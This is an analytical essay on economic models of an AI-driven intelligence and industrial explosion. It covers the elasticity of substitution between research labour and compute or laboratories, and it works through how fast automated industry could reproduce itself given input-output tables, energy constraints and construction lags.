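*Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020) compares the growth of research effort with the growth of technology in many fields and in the economy as a whole. For the whole economy between 1930 and 2015, it estimates that β is 3.1 if λ is 1, and 2.4 if λ is 0.75. The ratio β/λ is therefore 3.1 or 3.2, and rounding it to 3 makes laboratories look slightly more effective than these estimates imply.

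Technology in this calculation means total factor productivity. Doubling it would be a very large change, because the same workers and machines would produce twice as much. Total factor productivity is a poor measure of how many discoveries scientists make.

Bloom and his co-authors measure research effort as an "effective number of researchers". The OECD points out that this is not a headcount, because research spending also pays for equipment and materials. The ratio therefore describes the return to a mixture of people and laboratories. Applying it to laboratories alone assumes that they have become the limiting input and that everything else is abundant. If staff and equipment grew roughly in step over those 85 years, the historical data cannot show what either would have achieved alone.

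Individual fields differ widely from the average. Bloom and colleagues found that keeping up the doubling of chip density takes more than 18 times as many researchers as in the early 1970s. Research effort therefore grew by roughly 7% a year while chip density grew by about 35%, a ratio of about 0.2. If the same ratio held for laboratories, doubling them every five years would double chip density every year, though a doubling of chip density is worth much less to the economy than a doubling of total productivity. For AI software, published estimates collected in *Efficiency vs Capability in the Intelligence Explosion* (Tadepalli, 2026) imply ratios between about 0.25 and 1.2. A model of a single field therefore needs a ratio for that field.

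Economists also disagree about what caused the trend. Asterisk's *Ideas Aren't Getting Harder to Find* disputes the popular explanation that productivity growth has slowed because the easy ideas are gone. If something else caused the slowdown, a large expansion of laboratories might produce more progress than the ratio implies, or less if that cause persisted.

### Evidence from AI companies

Whitfill and Wu made the first estimate of σ from company data for frontier AI research, where chips serve as the laboratory. They collected 27 yearly observations from OpenAI, DeepMind, Anthropic and DeepSeek between 2014 and 2024, then measured how much more computing power per employee the companies used as computing power became cheaper relative to wages.

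When computing is measured as raw computing power, the estimated elasticity of substitution (σ) between thinking and computing power is 2.58. The estimate is high because computing power became much cheaper relative to wages, and companies bought so much more of it that the share of wages in research costs fell. If that estimate is right, thinking and computing power are good substitutes, and a fixed stock of chips would not cap progress.

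Counting near-frontier experiments, whose size grows with the largest training runs, reversed the result. Those runs grew quickly, so each experiment became more expensive relative to wages, yet the share of spending that went to wages fell. The estimate of σ was −0.10. A negative value makes no sense in the model, but this one is statistically indistinguishable from zero, and a σ of zero would mean that extra researchers achieve nothing without extra experiments.

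In Whitfill and Wu's model, the two results lead to opposite forecasts. If σ is above 1, better software alone can cause an intelligence explosion as long as λ is greater than β. If σ is below 1, it can do so only if β is negative, meaning that ideas become easier to find as technology advances. Whitfill and Wu consider that implausible, because a constant number of human researchers could then cause an explosion too.

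The data are too weak to decide between the two versions. Companies do not publish how much computing power they use for research, so the paper assumes that it was always a third of what they used for training. That ratio comes from a press report about OpenAI in 2024. Applying it to every company and year implies that the number of near-frontier experiments never changed, so the paper warns that its estimate for such experiments could be badly wrong. The headcounts include staff who do no research, and many of the wages are estimates from job advertisements and similar sources.

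The contrast held in several checks. With DeepMind alone, for example, σ was 2.30 for raw computing power and −0.01 for near-frontier experiments. Whitfill and Wu describe the results of all their checks as qualitatively similar, but the estimate for raw computing power dropped to 0.89 when they calculated the price of computing power differently. A value below 1 implies a ceiling, although the margin of error is too wide to rule out 1. With equal weights, the ceiling at 0.89 would be above 300 times today's effort.

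Modellers of other sciences also have to choose what to count. In biology, they can count every hour that an instrument runs, or only the experiments large enough to settle a question. If future questions need larger experiments, a laboratory can add equipment and still settle fewer questions per year.

Some forecasts leave out experiments. In Tadepalli's simulations, a software intelligence explosion occurs in 49% of cases. But his model uses computing power only to run AI researchers, so, as he notes, it does not show when a shortage of experiments would prevent an explosion.

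### Which arguments carry over from chips to laboratories

Davidson thinks σ in AI research is most likely between 0.83 and 1. In that range, software progress could become more than 30 times as fast with a fixed stock of chips. Some of his reasons for this estimate apply to physical laboratories much more than others do.

Davidson's doubts about the economic estimates apply in every field. Economists usually observe the ratio of workers to capital changing by a factor of only about two, so their estimates may not hold for much larger changes. They also look at what happens when companies hire more workers, not cleverer or faster ones. In a survey that Davidson cites, eight AI researchers guessed how much progress would speed up if every researcher at a company were as good as its best one, and the median answer was sixfold. Better chemists would presumably also learn more from the same reactors.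 But these weaknesses do not show that σ is high, because it could also be lower than the estimates suggest once thinking is a million times more abundant.

Estimates over longer periods tend to be higher, which Davidson explains with a hypothesis by the economist Charles Jones. If a factory suddenly doubles its workforce, the workers get in each other's way until managers reorganise production. AI researchers might reorganise their work within days or weeks, since much of it is code. A biology laboratory that wants to work differently often has to order, install and test new equipment. The argument also applies to laboratories, but with the delays that a shortage of laboratories causes.

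Davidson's argument about the efficiency of experiments applies poorly to laboratory research. Better AI algorithms let researchers run more experiments on the same chips, but a better battery does not help a chemist test the next one. Research on instruments can make later experiments more efficient, but only after someone manufactures and installs the new instruments.

Sceptics answer that only near-frontier experiments count, and that better algorithms do not increase their number. Davidson replies that the world can run far fewer of these experiments than it could ten years ago, because training runs have grown faster than the total supply of chips, yet algorithmic progress has not slowed. This is good evidence that AI researchers can learn from small experiments, but it does not show whether toxicologists can.

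He also finds ceilings below ten implausible, because AI researchers with unlimited time could run smaller experiments, design them better and stop them early. He notes that a washing machine factory has no counterpart to a smaller experiment. Scientific laboratories fall somewhere between AI research and the factory. A chemist can try a reaction in a test tube before filling a reactor, and a drug company can stop a failing trial. But a side effect that affects one patient in ten thousand will rarely show up in a trial with a hundred, however carefully researchers design it.

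AI developers can also choose among several routes to better systems, and Davidson argues that a shortage of computing power stops them only if it blocks every route. Society as a whole can similarly concentrate on technologies that need few experiments, but a company that wants to cure a particular disease has much less choice.

A reader commenting on Davidson's post used history to argue against a low σ. Over 13 years, the computing power available for AI experiments has grown by about eight orders of magnitude, and research labour by only three or four. If σ were low, one of the two inputs should have become almost worthless, yet companies still spend heavily on both. Davidson found this persuasive against the version with raw computing power, but less so against the version with near-frontier experiments, whose number has changed much less. There is no comparable test for physical equipment,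 because economists have seen the ratio of equipment to labour change by a factor of only about two.

Another reader objected that nobody gets better at chemistry by experimenting with chips. A researcher has to keep seeing new results to know which experiments are worth doing, because that knowledge goes out of date as the field moves on. Davidson replied that copies of an AI system can share what they learn. If an advance takes a thousand experiments, a human expert may learn from ten of them and an AI system from all thousand. This would make AI systems better than people at judging which experiments to do, but someone would still have to run the thousand experiments.

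Even for AI research, Davidson sees only a 10 to 40% chance that effective training compute could rise at least 100,000-fold in under a year without more hardware. He also thinks that whether σ is 0.83 or 1 makes little difference until thinking has grown about 100,000-fold, but the formula suggests that it matters earlier. With equal weights, a thousandfold increase in thinking raises research effort 32-fold at σ = 1 but only about tenfold at σ = 0.83. A 100,000-fold increase raises it 316-fold at σ = 1 and 20-fold at σ = 0.83.

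### Better experiments

MacAskill and Moorhouse accept that a shortage of equipment would slow research, but expect abundant AI thinking to make up for much of the slowdown. If experiments were the bottleneck, it would be worth devoting the equivalent of millions of years of human research to choosing the most useful ones, designing them and analysing the data in detail. AI systems could also be experts in many fields at once and notice when a result in one field answers a question in another.

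A model can represent better experimental design by multiplying the number of laboratories by the amount researchers learn from each experiment. If better design let them learn ten times as much, it would have the same effect as doubling the number of laboratories 3.3 times. That would replace about 17 years of construction if laboratories double every five years, or a little over three years if they double annually. This gain could come early in a takeoff, before many new laboratories are ready.

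However, experiments would have to keep getting more informative to have a lasting effect on growth. A single tenfold improvement raises the level of research effort, but after that the growth of laboratories again determines how fast the effort grows. How much more informative experiments can become is hard to judge. Researchers waste many experiments today, and better planning could avoid much of that. But an experiment with a yes-or-no result can at most halve the number of equally likely explanations. Any finite set of measurements also fits more than one theory, so at some point only new measurements can settle which is right.

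MacAskill and Moorhouse assume that physical constraints would increase the thinking needed for a century of progress in a decade tenfold, from about 1,000 to 10,000 times today's amount. A calculation in a footnote supports this, but it uses σ = 1, where extra thinking can always compensate for missing equipment. With σ = 1, a physical share of 30% and no growth in equipment, 10,000 times the thinking raises total research effort about 630-fold. This is just enough, since they estimate that a century in a decade requires a rise of at least 600-fold. If σ is clearly lower, their allowance for physical constraints is much too small. In their conservative scenario, AI research effort grows ten-millionfold in a decade. With the same physical share and no growth in equipment, total research effort would rise about 79,000-fold at σ = 1, but only 105-fold at σ = 0.8.

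They also consider a more pessimistic case, in which researchers do the tasks that can run in parallel first and then increasingly have to wait for experiments that must run in sequence. They model this by having the rate of progress grow only with the logarithm of research effort. Ten million times the effort then raises technological growth only about 13-fold, from 1.5% to 19.6% a year, even though the calculation ignores that ideas become harder to find. They concede that the case for a century of progress in a decade is no longer clear under these assumptions.

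### Weak links

Jones and Tonetti are more sceptical about how much abundant cognitive work can raise output. They compare the tasks in an economy to the links of a chain. When σ is below 1, every task is essential, and infinite output in some tasks cannot make up for scarcity in the others. Their baseline value for σ between tasks is 0.3, well below most of the values discussed so far. They take cognitive work to be a third of the economy. If AI did all of it with infinite productivity, total output would rise by only 18% at σ = 0.3 and by 50% at σ = 0.5.

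The same formula gives a higher ceiling for research, because thinking accounts for a larger share of the cost. If that share were 70%, unlimited thinking would multiply research effort by 1.68 at σ = 0.3 and by 3.3 at σ = 0.5. Both gains are tiny compared with a millionfold increase in the number of researchers. Benjamin Jones, another economist cited by Jones and Tonetti, suggests that bottlenecks may limit AI's effect on growth even when AI automates research and development.

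MacAskill and Moorhouse answer that overall progress depends on the average across fields, not on the slowest one. Mathematics, computer science and simulation-heavy fields could advance so much that medicine would hardly affect the total. But they note in a footnote that when productivity in an industry rises quickly, its products become cheap, and if people do not buy much more of them, the industry shrinks as a share of the economy. Much of the remaining spending then goes to fields where progress is slow. How much this matters depends on whether cheap mathematics and software can replace what people want from medicine, energy or transport.

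Weak links can also become stronger. Jones and Tonetti simulate an economy that gradually automates the production of both goods and ideas. If machines improve as they have in the private business sector, growth reaches only about 2.5% a year by 2075. If machines everywhere improve as fast as in the computer industry, growth approaches 10% by 2040. Weak links delay the explosion in this case, but income still becomes infinite before 2060 unless people must always do some of the tasks.

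The weak links in the simulation are tasks that only people can do. Ideas come from spending part of the economy's output on research, so a richer economy immediately has more research equipment. The simulation therefore does not test what happens when laboratories are scarce. A delay in building them would add another weak link and slow the acceleration further.

Scarcity would also make laboratories more valuable, because almost every further gain in research effort would have to come from them. Research funders would therefore want to spend their next dollar on equipment. MacAskill and Moorhouse expect this incentive to draw a great deal of investment into experiments.

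Existing research budgets could pay for some of the growth in laboratories. If AI did all the work of today's research staff at negligible cost, funders could move the 70% that now goes to salaries into equipment and materials. Spending on these would rise 3.3-fold, or about 1.7 doublings. After that one-time increase, laboratories could keep multiplying only if they received a growing share of total output or if the economy grew faster.

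## How fast could automated industry reproduce itself?

Laboratories depend on other industries for concrete, pumps, microscopes and computers, so over the long run their number cannot grow faster than the output of those industries. Giving laboratories a larger share of industrial output speeds up their growth only temporarily, since raising the share from 1% to 10% allows about 3.3 extra doublings.

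A modeller who assumes that laboratories double every year also assumes that factories, mines and power stations can. Forethought and the researcher Damon Binder have estimated how fast industry could grow once AI and robots do all the work. Both arrive at a doubling time of about a year, though they disagree about some of the steps.

### Three stages of an industrial explosion

An industrial explosion is an acceleration of physical production in which automated factories build more automated factories. In a research note for Forethought, Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar divide it into three stages. First, AI systems direct human workers. Then robots replace the workers, and finally very small machines build a wide range of structures within physical limits. Davidson and Hadshar describe the note as rough and published it to get feedback.

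They expect this explosion to start after AI has begun to automate cognitive work, and to be slower at first. A company can run millions of copies of an AI system as soon as it has trained one, but would need years to build millions of robots.

In the first stage, workers might wear cameras and microphones so that AI systems could watch them, advise them and coordinate large projects. Forethought estimates that this could raise physical output about tenfold:

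| Source of the gain | Increase in output |
|---|---|
| More productive workers | about 2 times |
| Better-run organisations | about 3 times |
| More manual workers, as AI takes over office work | about 2 times |
| Total | about 10 times (the exact product is 12) |

The first factor reflects the gap between a firm's best and average workers, and the second reflects the gap between top and average firms. These gaps probably overlap, since better workers are part of what makes a top firm. The estimate also leaves out the extra machines that twice as many workers would need.

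Binder makes a much more cautious estimate in Part 3 of his 2026 series of posts, *The AI Industrial Explosion*. A factory at the 90th percentile of its industry produces roughly 50% more than the average factory from the same inputs. But differences that AI could plausibly remove, such as poor management, explain only about a third of the variation between factories. Closing that part of the gap would raise output by little more than 10%, compared with the threefold gain from better organisation in Forethought's table.

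Even a full tenfold gain would equal only 3.3 doublings, so continued growth requires the second stage.

### What factories produce with their capital

Once robots do the physical work, growth depends on how much new capital the existing capital can make in a year. Forethought estimates this from American national accounts. In 2022, US manufacturers used about $5.4 trillion of buildings and equipment and produced about $2.6 trillion of value added, which is the value of their output minus the cost of the materials and services they bought. If all of that value added were new factories and machines, manufacturers could reproduce their capital in 5.4 ÷ 2.6 = 2.1 years.

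The note's calculation has two errors. It gives both amounts in billions instead of trillions. The doubling time is capital divided by yearly value added, but the summary table shows the inverse ratios.

The estimate of 2.1 years also leaves out compounding and wear, whose effects nearly cancel. If every new factory starts producing immediately, capital grows at a continuous rate of 48% a year and doubles in 1.4 years. If 10% of the capital wears out each year, the rate falls to 38% and the doubling time rises to 1.8 years.

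Davidson and Hadshar then adjust the figure. Complex factories often take more than a year to build, which lengthens the doubling time slightly. Human labour makes up very roughly half of the cost of producing physical capital, and robots would cost something too, but they expect round-the-clock operation to outweigh this. They think better management by AI could shorten the doubling time by a factor of two to four. Their overall estimate is one year or less. A separate calculation, based on how soon a humanoid robot would earn back its cost, gives a similar result.

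Most of the reduction in doubling time from two years to one comes from AI management, and the evidence for it is the same comparison of workers and firms as in the first stage. With Binder's smaller estimate of that gain, the doubling time would stay closer to two years unless longer working hours made up the difference. Forethought's main text puts the initial doubling time at around a year, but its appendix ends with "on the order of a few years". For comparison, the number of robots in the world last took six years to double, while solar panels, smartphones and electric cars have doubled about every two years when demand was high.

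A blog post, *The Labor-From-Factories Explosion*, used a similar argument to suggest that the economy might double every month or so. It relies on an AK model, in which output is proportional to capital because machines can replace almost all workers. For the economy to double monthly, each dollar of capital would have to produce about $8 of new capital a year. US manufacturers now produce about 48 cents per dollar of capital, so monthly doubling would require capital to become about 17 times as productive.

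### Would production speed up?

With unchanging technology, the growth rate stays constant. But manufacturers usually become better at making a product as they make more of it, and economists describe this with a learning curve, also called an experience curve. Forethought assumes that if robots become twice as easy to make, their growth rate doubles. Its authors found no trustworthy learning curve for robots, so they used figures from other sectors:

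| Sector | Doublings of production needed to halve the cost |
|---|---|
| Chemicals | 1 to 10 |
| Hardware | 1 to 2.5 |
| Energy | 2 to 10 |
| Agriculture | 2 to 10 |
| Whole economy | 3 |
| Computer chips (Moore's law) | 0.2 |

The last three rows, from the study by Bloom and colleagues, count research spending instead of units produced. Applying them to robots requires assuming that research on robots doubles whenever the number of robots does. Davidson and Hadshar conclude that the number of robots would double one to five times before its growth rate doubled.

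Suppose the growth rate doubles after every three doublings, as the figure for the whole economy suggests, and the first doublings take a year each:

| Doublings | Time for each | Years since the start | Size of the stock |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 to 3 | 12 months | 3 | 8 times |
| 4 to 6 | 6 months | 4.5 | 64 times |
| 7 to 9 | 3 months | 5.25 | 512 times |
| 10 to 12 | 1.5 months | 5.6 | 4,096 times |

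Each group of three doublings takes half as long as the one before. The total time is 3 + 1.5 + 0.75 + … = 6 years, at which point the formula gives an infinite number of robots. The total would be two years if the growth rate doubled after every doubling, and ten years if it doubled after every five.

Real growth would stop sooner than extrapolated learning curves suggest. Tom Davidson and Rose Hadshar of Forethought look to biology for a speed limit. Small organisms tend to reproduce faster than large ones; some bacteria double in hours, fruit flies can double in days, and rats need about six weeks. Davidson and Hadshar therefore consider days or weeks a reasonable minimum doubling time for very small machines. They also calculate that 5% of the sunlight reaching the Earth could power 100 trillion humanoid robots that use as much energy as people do, about a billion times as many as manufacturers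 have built so far. By that point, their middle learning curve would have cut the doubling time to a few hours, and their fastest one to less than a second. The last result is absurd, but it comes from the same method, which extrapolates learning curves far beyond the range in which anyone has observed them.

A limit on the doubling time matters long before then. If no doubling could take less than six months, the stock in the example would be 512 times its initial size after six years instead of infinite. Lower costs also don't necessarily mean faster construction. Robots are only part of the capital that has to grow, and Forethought notes that factories, machines or infrastructure could hold back growth if they improve more slowly than robots.

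### What input-output tables record

The ratio of capital to value added in manufacturing has a similar gap, because it leaves out the power stations, mines and roads that supply manufacturers with electricity, ore and transport. Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* tries to include the whole supply chain. Binder, who works at the funder Coefficient Giving (formerly Open Philanthropy), published the series as forum posts. He wrote the appendices, which contain most of the method, with heavy use of AI.

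Binder's main source is the US government's input-output tables, which record what each industry buys from every other. He explains that the Census Bureau asks businesses about their purchases every five years, and the Bureau of Economic Analysis combines the answers. The entries for aluminium smelting, for example, list the electricity, ore and machining it uses. Other tables list the buildings and equipment that each industry owns. The economist Wassily Leontief developed the method in the 1930s, and in 1945 he used it to project America's steel requirements for 1950 to within a couple of percentage points.

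Binder uses the tables for 2017, the most recent detailed set, and divides the economy into 398 sectors. He adds roads, water systems and public power utilities, which raises the total capital stock from about $27 trillion to $34 trillion. In Part 1 he assumes that AI and robots can do all the work but that technology doesn't otherwise improve.

The calculation starts from a material balance. For each good:

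yearly output = goods used up in production + new capital + replacement of worn-out capital + household consumption + exports

To find the highest possible growth rate, Binder sets consumption and exports to zero. Everything that industry makes then goes back into production. He looks for proportions between the sectors that allow all of them to grow at the same rate, which economists call a balanced growth path. If x is the list of outputs of all sectors and g the common growth rate, the balance becomes:

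x = U x + W x + g B x

U is a table of the goods each sector uses up per dollar of output, W contains the yearly replacement of worn-out capital, and B contains the capital each sector needs. The faster the economy grows, the more of its output must go to new capital. The maximum self-reproduction rate is the only growth rate g at which all the balances hold with positive output in every sector.

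### An example with two sectors

A hypothetical economy makes only machines and electricity. Its factories contain 100 machines, use 20 units of electricity a year, and produce 100 new machines a year. Generating one unit of electricity a year takes five machines in a power station, so the power stations also contain 100 machines.

The whole economy then has 200 machines. If a tenth of them wear out every year, 20 of the 100 new machines replace old ones and 80 are additions. The stock grows 40% a year (80 ÷ 200) and doubles in 1.7 years. Half of the additions go to factories and half to power stations, to keep the proportions right.

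Looking only at the machine factories would greatly overstate the growth rate, because additional factories would have no electricity without new power stations. The machine factories contain 100 machines and make 100 a year, so after wear they would appear to grow at 90% a year and double in nine months.

The balanced growth path describes an economy whose industries are already in the right proportions, unlike those of the American economy today. In Binder's fastest-growing economy, machinery makes up 17% of output, compared with 1% today, and construction makes up 20%, compared with 5%. An economy with too few machine factories first has to build more of them, which takes several years, so the maximum rate is a poor guide to growth at the beginning of a takeoff.

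### The growth rates

Binder calculates growth rates for several levels of utilisation. "Current" means that plants work as much as they do now. "Emergency" means that they run around the clock, as in a war, but still stop for maintenance and for equipment to cool. "Continuous" means that every plant runs all 168 hours of every week without any stops, which is a theoretical maximum. *The AI Industrial Explosion* gives these growth rates per year, with each row adding a correction to the one above:

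| | Current | Emergency | Continuous |
|---|---|---|---|
| Labour costs nothing | 0.61 | 0.85 | 1.38 |
| Robots and computing cost something | 0.56 | 0.79 | 1.26 |
| Mining needs twice as much capital | 0.51 | 0.70 | 1.20 |
| New capital takes time to install | 0.45 | 0.59 | 0.95 |
| Doubling time with these corrections | 1.5 years | 1.2 years | 9 months |

These rates compound continuously, so 0.59 a year means growth of about 80% over a year. Binder thinks an automated economy would probably operate between the emergency and continuous levels.

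Longer hours give a laboratory only a one-time gain, but they permanently raise the growth rate of a machine factory, because the factory makes more machines from the same capital every year and those machines help make others. Heavier use may wear machines out faster, but Binder found that even if all wear rose in proportion to output, the extra wear would lower the growth rate by only about 0.03 a year at the emergency level and 0.09 with continuous use.

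Binder repeated the calculation for 18 countries in the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, to check whether the result was specific to the United States. He used coarser tables of 45 sectors, assumed free labour, and left out Ireland and the United Kingdom because of problems with their data. The mean for the other 16 is 0.54 a year, or a doubling time of 1.3 years, with a range from 0.39 in Germany to 0.68 in France. The figure for the United States is 0.54 in this version instead of 0.61 because the coarser tables average very different industries together.

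The check makes it unlikely that the result is peculiar to the United States, but it cannot reveal a mistake in the method, because it applies the same calculation to all 16 countries. The agreement with Forethought's estimate is also weaker evidence than it looks, because Davidson and Hadshar credit Binder and a colleague with suggesting the manufacturing ratio, and both estimates use figures from the Bureau of Economic Analysis.

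### Metals and energy

A rapidly growing economy would use up the best mineral deposits and have to mine poorer ones, which takes more equipment for each tonne of metal. Copper is the most important example. According to *The AI Industrial Explosion*, the average grade of copper ore has fallen from roughly 2% in 1900 to 0.5% today. Since nearly all the copper ever mined is still in use, doubling the world's capital would require mining about as much copper as has been mined so far. Binder estimates that copper mines would then need 1.4 times as much capital per tonne as now, and 3.3 times as much in an economy ten times today's size.

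Realistic increases in the cost of metals reduce the growth rate by only about 0.02 a year, because mining is a small part of the economy. If mines for copper, nickel, lead and zinc needed 20 times as much capital as they do now, the growth rate at emergency utilisation would fall only from 0.79 to 0.75. Manufacturers could also replace some copper with aluminium, which is far more abundant.

Energy is a bigger problem. About 1,500 billion barrels of recoverable oil remain, roughly half of the original total. Binder estimates that building an economy twice today's size would take 700 to 1,000 billion barrels, and building one five times today's size would take 2,500 to 3,500 billion. At his corrected emergency rate, an economy grows fivefold in less than three years, so oil would run short early in the explosion. Gas would last much longer and coal longer still, but burning coal on that scale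 would be catastrophic for the climate.

The economy would therefore probably have to switch to electricity from other sources. Binder calculated what this would do to the growth rate at emergency utilisation:

| Energy supply | Growth rate per year | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| Fossil fuels at today's extraction costs | 0.79 | 11 months |
| Oil and gas extraction needs five times as much capital | 0.58 | 14 months |
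| Nuclear power at projected 2030 costs | 0.50 | 17 months |
| Solar power with four hours of batteries, 2030 costs | 0.45 | 18 months |

Batteries account for much of the difference, since solar power without storage would allow a rate of 0.68. The calculation leaves out the additional transmission lines, storage and backup that a real grid would need.

Binder's main result accounts only roughly for poorer ores and the replacement of fossil fuels. He doubles the capital needs of mining to cover both, which lowers the growth rate from 0.79 to 0.70. Full electrification lowers it to 0.45 or 0.50, before any construction delays. If delays reduced these rates by the same proportion as in the main calculation, the rate would be about 0.4, and the doubling time would be about 1.7 years instead of 1.2. In his later article, Binder also puts the doubling time of an electrified economy closer to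 two years than one.

### Consumption and laboratories

People would also want to consume some of what the robots make. Americans currently consume about four-fifths of output, and most of what they invest replaces worn-out capital. Using a standard economic model of how people weigh consumption now against consumption later, *The AI Industrial Explosion* estimates growth rates of 0.32 a year at emergency utilisation, which would double the economy in 2.2 years, and 0.57 with continuous use, which would double it in 1.2. Binder's later article gives a doubling time of 20 months for an economy that reinvests half its output. This is a growth rate of about 0.42 a year, roughly half of what he found before correcting for mining and delays.

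He considers it conservative to assume that owners would reinvest only half their output, because a country that consumed less could soon overtake its rivals. If two countries could each grow at 0.8 a year but one reinvested only half its output, the other would produce about twice as much after two years. This is a reason to expect high reinvestment, but it depends on countries competing mainly through industrial output, and nobody has observed how governments and voters behave when an economy can double every year.

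In Binder's calculation, a laboratory is similar to a consumer good. It takes up machines and buildings but makes no new ones. Its discoveries could make factories more productive, but the calculation excludes new technology. A society that wants more experiments therefore has to slow its industry to some extent. In the invented economy with 100 new machines a year, the trade-off looks like this:

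| Share of new machines that goes to laboratories | Growth rate of industry | Doubling time |
|---|---|---|
| None | 40% | 1.7 years |
| 10% | 35% | 2.0 years |
| 50% | 15% | 4.6 years |
| 80% | 0% | Never |

Suppose two such economies start with 22 machines in their laboratories, and one always gives laboratories 10% of new machines while the other always gives them half. The second has more laboratories for almost eleven years, and then the first overtakes it. Anyone who wants scientific results within a decade therefore has a reason to divert a large share early, even though this slows industry down. A model that lets laboratories grow at the maximum self-reproduction rate leaves out this choice, because at that rate no machines are left for laboratories.

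### Better and older production methods

Part 1 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* assumes that factories keep their present methods, with robots in place of workers. In Part 3, Binder lets the methods change, but only to ones that exist now or existed in the past. His central estimate of the growth rate rises to between 1 and 2 a year, a doubling time of four to eight months. He did not recalculate the effects of mining and energy for this version.

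He starts from a rate of 0.68 at emergency utilisation, which includes delays for each sector but assumes permits take no time and builders match the fastest projects on record. He then removes everything companies need only because they employ people, such as offices, payroll departments and driver's cabs. This raises the rate to 0.88 and is the improvement he is most confident in.

Three further changes are less certain. Average factories could become more like the best ones. Companies could build cheaper equipment that wears out sooner, since there is little use in a machine lasting 30 years if the economy doubles every year and is a billion times larger by then. Companies could also use more labour and less equipment, since robots and computing would cost about 8% of today's wages for the same work. All four changes together raise the rate to 1.28, or to 1.41 if equipment becomes much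 cheaper.

The evidence for some of these gains is weak. The estimates of how far each type of equipment could be simplified come from Claude, Anthropic's AI model, and Binder notes that no measurements support them. He relies on studies of small wage changes to estimate the switch to more labour, although labour becomes about 92% cheaper in his scenario.

Binder's historical comparison has a firmer basis. Using input-output tables that go back to 1947, he found that the self-reproduction rate of the American economy, calculated as if labour were free, has more than halved since then. Companies replaced workers with machines, so they now need more capital for the same output. If robots were cheap, some of the old methods would be better. For example, a steel mill with fifty workers and little equipment would be better than one with five workers and a lot of equipment.

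Binder identified 97 goods that he could compare across the decades and used a computer to choose the best method for each from five different years. The rate is 1.12 if he uses only the goods that are easiest to compare, such as tonnes of metal, and removes offices and similar costs. It reaches 1.69 to 1.84 with all 97 goods and most of the other improvements. Modern laboratories would benefit less directly, because many of their instruments did not exist in 1947. Cheaper steel and aluminium would help to build the laboratories, but the instruments would still need recent methods.

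The historical decline also weakens Forethought's argument from learning curves. Manufacturing costs fell for seven decades even though capital's rate of self-reproduction also fell, because much of the saving was in labour. Halving a product's cost therefore does not always let machines make it twice as fast. Engineers in an automated economy would have more reason to save capital, so the future trend could differ, but past cost reductions do not show how fast it would be.

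A reader commenting on Part 3 made a cruder calculation for a machine shop that copies itself. With human staff, its capital also doubled in about a year. Running around the clock, using shorter-lived equipment and making everything five times smaller cut the doubling time to about five weeks. Most industrial processes run faster at a smaller scale, although the reader named ovens and electric motors as exceptions. The small machines would eventually have to build full-sized ones, and the reader did not work out the best time to switch.

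### Could chip production double every year?

All these growth rates require every essential industry to keep pace, and critics doubt that makers of advanced computer chips could. Chip production is extremely complex, its factories and machines take a long time to build, and an automated economy would need chips for all its AI workers and robots.

Binder, who posts on the forum as djbinder, replied that chips are only a small part of the physical capital such an economy needs, even under pessimistic assumptions about their cost. In his fastest-growing economy, data centres account for 0.5% of output. He also argued that the industry could make up for long construction times by starting more factories. If a chip factory takes three years to build and the economy grows at 0.59 a year, the economy will be almost six times larger when the factory opens. Builders must therefore start almost six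 times as much capacity as current production requires, which is affordable if the industry is small.

This answers the objection that chips would cost too much, but not the objection that some chipmaking machinery might be impossible to produce quickly at any price. If the makers of the most advanced chip-printing machines could double their output only every three years, and nothing could replace those machines, the supply of chips would eventually slow the whole economy, however little chips cost. Manufacturers might avoid this by using older types of chip, which are easier to make, or by finding ways to run AI on fewer chips.

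Binder's data cannot settle the question. The government publishes capital stocks for only about 70 broad industries, so *The AI Industrial Explosion* assigns each of its 398 sectors the average capital needs of its group. That average hides any unusual needs of chip factories. In the same reply, djbinder acknowledged that a larger sector might contain a hidden bottleneck and that he had not investigated this in detail. A shortage of electron microscopes or other laboratory instruments would be just as hard to see in an input-output table.

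### Possible or likely?

Grilo (2026), in *How Fast Is Post-AGI Growth?*, accepts that Binder has shown an industrial explosion to be possible but thinks, without elaborating, that his analyses "say very little about its likelihood". This is a fair description of the calculation. Input-output tables can show how fast an economy could grow if machines did all the work and owners reinvested the output, but not whether either will happen. Binder makes a similar point in *The AI Industrial Explosion*, where he interprets economists' forecasts of slow growth as predictions that full automation will not happen, and allows that the economists may be right.

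Binder bases his case that an explosion is likely on other arguments. He expects that if one country banned automated industry, others would allow it and become far richer. He also argues that automation need not be complete. If people still had to do one task in 20, the workers freed from the other 19 could move to that task, and production could grow 20-fold before running short of workers. At a growth rate of 0.59 a year, this would take about five years, and he expects AI to master the remaining tasks by then. This assumes that almost any worker can learn the remaining task. If it took years of specialised training, the shortage would begin much sooner.

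## How much do construction times change the result?

Binder gets a growth rate of 0.79 a year by assuming that a factory starts working as soon as industry has produced its parts. Most factories take one to two years to build, and in the meantime their steel, concrete and machines produce nothing. An economy therefore grows more slowly when its factories take longer to build, even if its machines are just as productive.

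### A model with one kind of capital

Part 3 of *The AI Industrial Explosion* explains the effect with an imaginary economy that uses a single good to make more of the same good. Suppose that $100 of capital produces $79 of new capital a year, after replacing what wears out. If the new capital starts work at once, the stock grows at 0.79 a year. Now suppose that capital started today works only after a construction lag of L years. The capital that comes into service today then dates from L years ago, when the economy was smaller and produced less:

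capital coming into service per year = g0 × (capital in service L years ago)

Here g0 is the growth rate without a lag. If the economy grows steadily at the rate g, the stock L years ago was smaller than today's by a factor of e^(gL). Dividing both sides by today's stock gives g = g0 ÷ e^(gL), or:

g × e^(gL) = g0

The equation is quick to solve by trial and error. With g0 = 0.79 and a lag of two years, a guess of 0.5 for g makes the left side 1.36, which is too high, and a guess of 0.3 makes it 0.55, which is too low. The solution is g = 0.374. The next table gives g for other lags, calculated from the equation rather than taken from Binder's posts.

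| Construction lag | Growth rate per year | Doubling time | Multiple after ten years of steady growth |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.79 | 0.9 years | 2,700 |
| 6 months | 0.59 | 1.2 years | 360 |
| 1 year | 0.49 | 1.4 years | 130 |
| 2 years | 0.37 | 1.9 years | 42 |
| 3 years | 0.31 | 2.2 years | 22 |
| 5 years | 0.24 | 2.9 years | 11 |

A five-year lag adds only about two years to the doubling time. But small differences in doubling time compound, so after a decade the economy with the lag is about 250 times smaller than one without it.

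### Why the doubling time rises more slowly than the lag

A construction lag holds back growth less when the economy grows slowly, because the economy that started today's new factories was closer to its present size. With a two-year lag, the economy can grow at 0.37 a year. At that rate, it was 47% of its present size two years ago, and the factories it started then now expand the stock by 0.47 × 0.79, or 37% a year, which matches the growth rate. Growth of 0.79 a year is impossible, because the economy would have been only a fifth of its present size two years ago, and the factories opening now would expand the stock by only 16% a year.

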